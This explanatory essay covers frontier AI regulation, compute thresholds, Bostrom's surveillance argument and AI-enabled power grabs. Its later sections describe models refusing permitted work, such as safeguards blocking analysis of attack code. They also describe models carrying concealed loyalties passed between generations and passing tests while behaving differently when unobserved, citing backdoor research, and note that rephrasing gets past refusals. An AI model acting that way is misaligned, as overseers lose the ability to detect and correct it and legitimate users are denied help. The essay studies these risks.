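4. **Placing inspectors in laboratories.** Amodei wants outside evaluators to have much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do. SAFE would use government staff. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to object before the police search their guest records without a warrant, and treated only a few industries, such as firearms dealers, as exceptions. Congress could try to add frontier AI to that short list. Homes have stronger protection, and inspectors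 would generally need a warrant to enter one.
5. **Limiting research.** The draft treaty would forbid research that makes training more efficient or helps developers to evade verification. FRONTIER and SAFE would instead make companies disclose more, at least about safety.

In the United States, the treaty's research ban would probably have to pass the Pentagon Papers test. Putting the ban in a treaty would not exempt it from that test, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights.

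A 2025 bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a testing programme for advanced AI and require a plan for permanent oversight. According to the text on congress.wiki, the plan must include proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware. Officials would learn little about private life from monitoring a few hundred data centres this way, but they would learn a great deal if the same software ran on personal computers.

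### A hobbyist, a university group and a laboratory

Whether a cap reaches personal computers depends on the thresholds. Suppose a hobbyist has two gaming graphics cards with about a sixth of the power of one H100. A university group has 32 H100s, and a frontier laboratory has 100,000. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and suppose that training uses half of that. One H100 then completes 4.3 × 10^19 operations a day. Running without a break, the three would reach the limits after these times:

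| | 10^22 (treaty: declare) | 10^24 (treaty: banned) | 10^26 (FRONTIER applies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 3.8 years | 380 years | 38,000 years |
| University group | 7 days | 2 years | 198 years |
| Frontier laboratory | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

FRONTIER would cover only the laboratory. The draft treaty would not cover the hobbyist, and few individuals were near its 16-chip limit, since sixteen H100s cost several hundred thousand dollars in 2025. The university group's cluster is above the limit, so the group would have to keep its chips in a monitored facility even if it used them only to study proteins. It would also have to declare any training run that lasted more than a week. Under the treaty, the laboratory could no longer train anything like its current models.

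These results hold only while training methods stay the same. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold each year. At a threefold rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 after a little over four years. That would be within the treaty's limit, and the university group could train the model in two years on its existing chips. After a little over eight years, the model would take 10^22 operations, and the hobbyist could train it without telling anyone.

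To keep today's frontier abilities out of reach, an international body would have to lower its limits as fast as methods improve. Within about four years the ban would start at 10^22 operations instead of 10^24. If the reporting threshold fell in proportion, to 10^20, the hobbyist's cards would pass it in two weeks. The draft allows the limits to change as methods improve, so inspectors could eventually need to know about ordinary home computers, even if nobody planned this at the start.

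Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban research on making AI more efficient, partly so that its computing limits could stay where they are and leave hobbyists free. This would restrict researchers to protect hobbyists, and if some of the research continued despite the ban, both groups could lose some freedom. The FRONTIER bill instead lets its regulator raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the bill cannot expand to cover hobbyists without a new vote in Congress. It would also miss a dangerous model trained with less computing than the threshold.

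### Capture and expansion

Opponents suspect that large companies want rules that only they can afford. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has thought hard about making AI safe but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects established laboratories to write the rules and shut out newcomers. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, says that many potential evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders.

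Personal ties do not show that a rule is bad, and Amodei's plan would exempt small companies. The suspicion about incumbents has better support in a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Amodei's November plan goes considerably further and would let the government block training. Lawmakers have reason to compare whatever Anthropic eventually supports with that plan.

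Like companies, groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause have asked for rules. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), they requested binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Under FRONTIER, an auditor and the developer it audits could have no financial interest in each other, and Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether the developers' auditors were independent. But each developer would still choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor who was too strict could lose a client, as an accountant can. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could test models itself, perhaps faster and more independently. That would reduce the companies' influence but give the state more power.

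The other worry is that officials will extend a narrow power to new uses, which depends largely on how Congress drafts the law. FRONTIER's orders expire, so officials would have to justify each extension. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, although the same bill covers anyone who releases an open-source system above its threshold. A proposed legal ban on superintelligence would give officials far more latitude. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", among other tests. Models already exceed most people at many mental tasks, so a hostile regulator could try to apply those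 words to products now on sale.

FRONTIER also does little to restrict the government's own conduct, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A company would need to guard against its model causing mass deaths, but a lawful military use of the same model would not count as a catastrophic risk. The Pentagon dispute showed how little the law forbids in military uses of AI.

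Supporters reply that without a statute, officials would keep exercising control through private letters, telephone calls and the unpublished framework. A company that received a FRONTIER order would know the grounds for it, when it would end and which court could hear a challenge, whereas in June 2026 Anthropic received a 90-minute demand with no details. This is the best argument for legislation on grounds of liberty, but it holds only if the statute replaces the other powers. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. Unless MONITOR also closed off export-control letters, officials could use whichever route had fewer safeguards.

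### The right to compute

Some opponents of limits on AI want the law to protect computing itself. In April 2025 Governor Greg Gianforte of Montana signed the Right to Compute Act, the first of its kind. Under the act, any state or local restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act treats such restrictions as affecting the rights to property and free expression, which avoids the question of whether code or model weights are speech. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, has promoted a similar text elsewhere.

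The Montana act protects less than its name suggests. It allows measures against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, and it requires a risk policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. The more important limit is that federal law prevails over state law. If Congress required people to register clusters of more than 16 chips, a Montana resident with 20 would have to register them, and running them unregistered would no longer be a lawful purpose under the act.

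These acts can still obstruct state safety laws, such as those that California, New York and Illinois have passed for large developers. A similar right in federal law would matter more. It could protect home machines below a fixed capacity from registration and inspection while allowing rules for data centres. Hobbyists would then have a guarantee that an agency could not remove by changing a threshold, but nobody would be inspecting their machines if training on them ever became dangerous.

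### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put the new majorities at 259 or more to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Republicans control both houses until the new members take their seats in January.

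No frontier AI bill had become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though the two are still talking. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends.

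State law was the main obstacle to agreement in the summer. FRONTIER's predecessor, a draft called the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought this provision made it harmful overall. The three main bills now let states keep stronger rules. This lets people turn to their state government if the federal regulator is captured, but developers complain about having to follow many sets of rules.

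President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged the industry to police itself. In September he and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord that includes outside safety audits, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told developers to hire the auditors by 31 December. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A united Democratic party would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override, but only four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. The first real test may therefore be whether Trump would sign a bill that limits his own officials as well as the companies.

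## Nick Bostrom's argument about watching everyone

Enforcing a cap on AI training might one day require inspectors to monitor home computers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks whether civilisation could come to depend on watching everyone, everywhere, in real time. The paper is about technology in general, and AI appears in it mainly as the means of surveillance.

### The argument

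1. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent anything.
2. The urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks that humanity has avoided one so far by luck.
3. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". Police cannot reliably stop every small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns. No institution reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And human motives vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.
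4. The hypothesis itself is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves that condition. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
5. Other remedies give only partial protection. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in itself, secrets leak or other scientists rediscover them, and punishment does not deter people who are ready to die.
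6. General protection would therefore require governments that can stop almost any forbidden act in advance, and a global authority that can make states cooperate.

Bostrom illustrates this by supposing that building an atomic bomb had taken only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, instead of scarce plutonium or enriched uranium. Officials could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but students would work out the secret and somebody would use it. If one person in a million were willing to do so, that would be about 8,200 people today.

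Bostrom also considers other dangers. Striking first might give states such an advantage that they go to war out of fear, millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up, or a carefully checked experiment might go wrong. Watching individuals is central only to preventing attacks with weapons that are easy to make. He concedes that stronger domestic control could make war between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

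### What Bostrom describes and what he endorses

To show what intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer in a monitoring centre watches the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and people monitor the officers. Bostrom writes that he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers how such a system could be used.

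Bostrom calculates that at 140 dollars per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. For 8.2 billion people, that is about 1.15 trillion dollars a year. He supposes the technology might reach that price, but does not work out what devices, storage and staff would cost. Cheaper AI makes the assumption more plausible, just as it could make it affordable to keep files on every American.

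Bostrom does not recommend building the system. He regards his hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that a general defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction would need worldwide real-time surveillance. This gives people a reason to want stronger policing and global governance, and the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger that reason. He does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against, and says little about those because he considers them well known. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine.

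Bostrom writes that if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens out of respect for their privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. He also doubts that governments could wait for clear evidence of danger before building a surveillance system, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He suggests they could build it early and leave it mostly unused. He accepts that this might make oppression more likely, and calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism".

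Readers disagree about how much of this Bostrom advocates. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the tags as his plan. Commenters objected that he only analyses the idea. The essay's author replied that the paper opens with a list of policy implications, including that some inventions would call for ubiquitous surveillance. The commenters are right that Bostrom only analyses the tags, but the author has a point about the list, because officials who read only that would get a stronger message than the paper supports.

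### How likely a black ball is

The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that he has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles kill about as many people per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. This is good evidence against a steady trend, but Bostrom worries about a sudden jump. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

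Nielsen thinks no ordinary test could settle whether the hypothesis is true, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that ruin remains very unlikely even with today's weak governance, and complains that most technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it. Whether an invention is ruinous also depends on its surroundings. For example, a germ that would cause a pandemic in one population may do little in another with better immunity.

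The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that engineers develop technologies step by step from existing ones, so researchers could map which lines of work lead towards danger and avoid them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who doesn't need to monitor every part to know which ones are likely to fail. Bostrom partly agrees, since he wants to slow dangerous research and speed up protective research. But a map helps only if governments and scientists everywhere follow it.

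### Whether defence can keep up

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* proposes inventing faster instead. Vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could protect people against an engineered germ without anyone watching them. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, then developing many technologies at once makes it more likely that the antidote comes before the danger or at the same time.

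A commenter replied that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. An attacker needs to succeed only once in one place, but a defence may have to work everywhere all the time. Covid-19 supports this objection. Scientists designed the leading vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise them for general use until December, and it took until about the start of 2022 to fully vaccinate half the world's population.

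The essay's author then restated the claim in terms of cost, so that a virus costing 5 dollars per infection might call for a vaccine at 1 dollar a dose. This framing is better, but it gives up the general argument for speed, because nobody knows in advance whether attack or defense will be cheaper. Bostrom's definition of a black ball also excludes the easy cases, such as a germ that cheap masks would stop.

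### Whether the system would work

Even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 8,200 people are plotting mass murder, and the system flags all of them along with one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag 820,000 innocent people, or 100 for each plotter. Bostrom expects the public would support jailing innocent people at that ratio after the loss of a few cities. Before any such attack, officers who found nothing behind 99 alarms out of 100 would probably start to ignore them.

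The tags also would not guard against the people who run them. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that states have come closest to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world state that had to stay in power to prevent disasters would have a motive to crush dissent, block inventions that created rival centres of wealth, and develop dangerous weapons for itself. One commenter replied that governments might need strong surveillance only for a limited period and for certain activities. That is a much narrower proposal, but governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends.

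Ćirković adds that heavier surveillance and policing could radicalise more people, which would seem to justify heavier policing still. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. Ćirković offers no data for the effect, and Bostrom's own reasoning implies that it would add little risk. The number of willing people needed for a disaster is uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing people is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, so Bostrom estimates that it would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. By the same logic, doubling their number would raise the risk by a similar amount.

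Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could be designed to protect liberty. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, knew about most citizens, yet has done much less harm. Most surveillance systems have developed with little outside oversight and no competing watchers, so he thinks they could be much improved. Bostrom similarly suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. These safeguards would have to last as long as the system and restrain the government that paid for it.

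### How being watched changes people

Surveillance also affects people who are never punished. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden that revealed the scale of the US National Security Agency's monitoring of the internet. In *Chilling Effects*, Jon Penney examined whether people then read less about sensitive subjects. He collected monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all, for 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He had 415 people rate how sensitive the topics were. He then fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the revelations, to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline.

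The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) reports that views immediately fell by more than 30%. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that average monthly views were 526,614 lower after June 2013. That is a fall of roughly a fifth. The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that views of articles about American security forces, presumably a safer subject, fell much less.

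The fall may have been smaller than it looks. The data cover only desktop computers, and readers were moving to phones, although a gradual move would not produce a sudden drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks. An earlier study of Google searches for sensitive terms found a fall of only 5%. Even a fall that small means people gave up some lawful reading because somebody might be watching.

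The Stasi provides evidence about the longer-lasting effects of surveillance. Its district offices recruited informers at different rates, so similar neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could have quite different numbers of informers. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, used these borders to separate the effect of spying from other regional differences. They found that even after reunification, people trusted one another and public institutions less where the Stasi had had more informers. This finding counts against Bostrom's hope that surveillance could increase trust by nearly eliminating crime. But it is not a close test of his system, because Stasi informers were often colleagues or friends of the people they spied on, and the Stasi served a dictatorship that used what it learned.

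### Weighing catastrophe against liberty

A simple calculation shows how these disagreements fit together. Let p be the chance, over a century, that an easily made weapon devastates civilisation, and e the share of that risk which universal surveillance would remove. Let q be the chance that the system turns into a lasting tyranny. Set the harm of devastation at 100, the harm of tyranny at 50, and the certain harm of being watched at 2. Building the system is worthwhile if

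p × e × 100 > 2 + q × 50

All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Assumptions | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10%, e = 50%, q = 10% | 5 | 7 | No |
| The weapon is likelier: p = 20% | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Safeguards are better: p = 10%, q = 2% | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| The weapon is unlikely: p = 1%, q = 2% | 0.5 | 3 | No |
| p = 20%, q = 10%, but narrower measures already remove 30 points of the 50% | 4 | 7 | No |

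The answer depends mainly on how likely surveillance is to prevent a catastrophe compared with how likely it is to create a tyranny. Keeping the system on standby helps less than one might expect, because it removes most of the 2 but leaves the risk of tyranny, which accounts for 5 of the 7 in the first row.

People who care about the distant future sometimes argue that even a 1% risk justifies almost anything, since devastation could deprive all later generations of their lives. If the harm of devastation is 100 times larger, the expected benefit in the fourth row rises to 50, well above the cost of 3. But a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also harm later generations. If its harm is also 100 times larger, the cost rises to 102 and again exceeds the benefit. Hanson similarly warned that it is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely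 disasters that call for less.

The last row matters most for policy. Supporters of universal surveillance have to show what it adds to laboratory checks, DNA screening and stockpiles of protective equipment, which restrict liberty far less. Bostrom's best answer is that these measures work only against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

### Identity checks and reports to the police

The closest real measures in 2025 and 2026 apply to what people type into AI services. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a check that might require developers to show government ID before using its most advanced models in their own software. In February 2026 it began letting security professionals verify themselves to use its models for sensitive cybersecurity work. These checks resemble the narrow steps Bostrom suggests, because they apply to dangerous abilities and leave ordinary users alone.

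Other identity checks are meant to protect children, and they affect many more adults. Since July 2025 Britain has required services that provide pornography, including AI services that generate it, to make sure users are over 18. Australia extended age checks to AI companion chatbots in March 2026. The GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would make chatbot companies verify the age of every user. Unlike a nationality check, an age check need not create combined records of identities and conversations, because a separate service could tell the company only that the user is an adult.

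Duties to report users are older and narrower. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are broader. They require providers to report users who break the law, and political speech can be illegal there.

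In August 2025 OpenAI said that its staff review conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that they may inform the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff had considered alerting the Canadian police but decided the case did not meet their threshold for doing so. After Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, the company lowered the threshold and said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

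The case for a duty to report is strong when a company knows of a specific threat. Therapists in California have had a similar duty since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the state's highest court required them to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. But a therapist knows the patient, whereas a chatbot company sees text from strangers, and ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one in 100,000 wrote something each week that looked like a violent plan, reviewers would have 8,000 cases a week, many of them from novelists, gamers and people describing thoughts that frighten them. If Penney's findings carry over to chatbots, some of those frightened people would stop asking for help.

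A law could limit this harm by requiring reports only of specific and serious threats, letting users challenge mistakes, and making companies publish how many reports they send and how many prove justified. The law still would not cover someone who runs an open-weight model at home, where no company reads the conversation. A careful attacker would have good reason to use such a model. A government determined to stop every attacker would therefore have to monitor the computer itself.

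## Automated police, armies and offices

Watching a whole population has always taken many people. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million East Germans, roughly one for every 180. A ruler who depends on that many people needs them to keep obeying. If AI systems did the work of informers, soldiers and clerks, a few people at the top might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

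### The people who can refuse

The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and gets the rest from the people he oppresses. People have to pass on the orders, drive the lorries and fire the rifles, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn the victims. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen. The commanders held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

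This check often fails. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. He went to prison, and in June his army, under a new commander, took part in the killings. But rulers cannot know beforehand how many people will refuse, and that uncertainty restrains even rulers who never give such an order.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states in line with what people want. It describes a loss of control without any coup or machine rebellion. Institutions replace people one job at a time because machines are cheaper or better, and people lose influence they hardly knew they had.

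They describe two ways security forces restrain a government. A government cannot badly mistreat the part of the population its soldiers and police come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance might let a state stop protests before they grew large enough to matter. The study of Chinese facial recognition gives this some support, since cameras weakened the link between fine weather and unrest, but human police still had to act on what the cameras recorded.

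States also listen to citizens because they depend on taxing their work. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped make their institutions more responsive. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, that revenue would have to come largely from the profits of AI companies and their owners. A government could then neglect its citizens' schooling and opinions without losing revenue.

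The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of soldiers and elites without taxing anyone much. The parallel is imperfect. Norway had parliamentary government for some 80 years before it found oil and has remained a democracy while growing rich from it, so good institutions can apparently survive a change in the state's source of income. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, so its history does not show what would happen in a state that no longer needed its citizens at all.

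The argument depends on AI replacing most human labour, which it has not done. Even if it did, a government could tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could live comfortably and still be powerless, with politicians relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

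### Clerks, agencies and votes

Bullock and colleagues study the same change in ordinary government offices. They examine what happens when AI makes judgements that individual officials used to make, reshapes agencies, and alters how the public tells the government what it wants.

Many laws work well enough only because officials do not enforce them strictly. A police officer will usually ignore a driver who rolls slowly past a stop sign at an empty junction, but in 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that let its cars do this. Bullock and colleagues fear "perfect enforcement", in which cheap monitoring lets a state punish every small breach. Perfect enforcement might shame legislators into repealing bad laws, but until they did, nearly everyone would be guilty of something, and officials who could still choose whom to charge could target critics.

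Crude software can be worse than capable AI. The US tax authority is unusually likely to audit poor families who claim a credit for low earners, and these audits disproportionately affect Black single mothers. This is partly because these families' returns are simple enough for a rule-based program to check. A better system could weigh a family's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

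Automation also changes who holds power inside an agency. Suppose a minister wants to stop paying benefits to the families of protesters. In an agency with 5,000 caseworkers, hundreds of people might have to carry out the instruction, and one of them would probably tell a journalist. If a single system decides every claim, the minister needs the cooperation of only the few engineers who can change it. Bullock and colleagues call the centralisation of control perhaps the most important danger in this part of government, and recommend agencies in which people supervise AI. Supervision helps only if the supervisors have time to think, and an official who approves 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each.

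Researchers have proposed gathering democratic feedback through "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could answer consultations or even vote on their behalf. These would let people have a say in thousands of decisions they have no time to study. But whoever trains the twins could bias the results, and Bullock and colleagues worry that people who delegate their vote give up a meaningful part in governing themselves.

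The state could also become too weak. If companies, citizens and criminals adopt AI faster than officials do, they could hide money in structures too complex for inspectors to follow, create convincing false identities or coordinate an insurgency. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might overwhelm agencies by volume alone. A tax office that kept all its human clerks to protect liberty could fail in this way, so refusing to automate is also risky.

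### A coup with few helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), consider a much faster danger. They ask how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy, and identify three developments that would make this easier:

- A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one leader.
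- The head of an AI company could build systems that appear to serve their users but are secretly loyal to that person.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattack.

One of their scenarios starts inside a company and ends with the armed forces:

1. AI systems come to do most of the research at a leading developer, so few employees know in detail how it makes a new model.
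2. The chief executive has these systems give the next model a secret loyalty and conceal it from testers.
3. Each generation of models helps to train the next and passes the loyalty on.
4. The armed forces adopt robots and drones that run on the models or on software the models wrote. These weapons pass security tests because they behave properly at first.
5. Once enough of them are in service, they seize control for the chief executive. They need not outnumber the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

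The scenario depends heavily on concealment, and there is some evidence that concealment can work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. They trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a hidden aim into a model and had four teams look for it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. An army that rents a model through a company's servers would also lack that access.

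Davidson and colleagues want developers to let auditors check their models for secret loyalties, governments to buy critical systems from several suppliers, and developers to share their strongest models with several independent groups. The last proposal conflicts with the security policy that the US government adopted in 2026, under which a few trusted partners get the most dangerous models first. That policy keeps the models from criminals but creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Giving access to legislators, courts and outside testers as well as the executive branch would reduce the conflict without opening the models to everyone.

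### Building refusal into the machine

If machines replace the people who could refuse an order, designers could try to make the machines refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should obey the law even when the person instructing them wants them to break it. Its definition of these agents, quoted in LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, covers systems that can do "anything a human can do in front of a computer" as well as an expert. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, specifies that the agent should interpret the law as if it applied to the agent as it does to a human.

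Under the proposal, agents would have legal duties without the rights of persons. The duties have to be built in because the usual deterrents don't work on software. A police officer who beats a prisoner on orders risks prison, but an AI agent without legal limits would be loyal to its boss and not deterred by punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent a henchman. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want proof that agents will refuse illegal instructions before they are given government power.

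An AI agent that follows the law can still do harm if the law permits or requires it. It could compile a file on every American from purchased data, because no US statute forbids that. In March 1933 the German parliament, with its Communist members in custody or in hiding, let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. An agent that followed only statutes would have carried out the decrees that followed. Designers could give constitutional rights priority over statutes and orders, but the agent would then have to interpret the constitution in the first hours of a crisis, before any judge had ruled. American suppliers also face a risk because a federal appeals court has held that limits trained into a model can count as manipulating it.

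Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law for giving duties to entities that are not legal persons, but doubts that the technology is ready, because a model may learn to act lawfully during tests and break the law when nobody is checking. Hernandez Delgado reports an experiment in which most of eight models refused more than 90% of 322 requests that breached the law of war, but calls such refusals fragile.

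Even a 90% refusal rate offers limited protection if an officer can keep rephrasing an order. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, 22 attempts give the officer about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Asking 22 human subordinates instead would create 22 potential witnesses.

### What models refuse now

Some developers already set limits on their models that the law doesn't require. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares it to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Whether models behave this way depends heavily on how the request reaches them.

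The most direct test is *The Dictatorship Eval*, in which the political scientist Hall gave five models 138 scenarios in March 2026. The scenarios were based on historical authoritarian methods, such as building a system to repress dissent or designing a court reform that ends judicial independence while seeming to modernise the courts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

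But when the same purposes were part of a programming task, all five models complied almost every time, although the surrounding code made the purpose plain. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. This is the more worrying result, because most work in an automated ministry would be maintenance on a system that someone else designed.

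Newer models appear to do better. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* lists overall scores from July 2026 for 20 models on a revised version of the test, with 103 scenarios at nine levels of difficulty:

| Model | Scenarios in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% |

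These totals may be unreliable, because the article's figures for individual levels contradict them. For example, it reports that Llama 4 Maverick refused every direct request but gives it an overall score of 0%. The differences between models matter more than the exact values, because if Claude refuses a government's request, the government can turn to DeepSeek, or take an open-weight model and train away any remaining refusals.

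Live in the Future argues that high scores are a defect, since models that refuse dictators also refuse ordinary users. The test contains only harmful requests, so it cannot show whether models refuse ordinary ones. The article gives better evidence in its example of Hugging Face, which investigated the attack on its systems in July. Commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's code because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from intruders, so the company used GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead.

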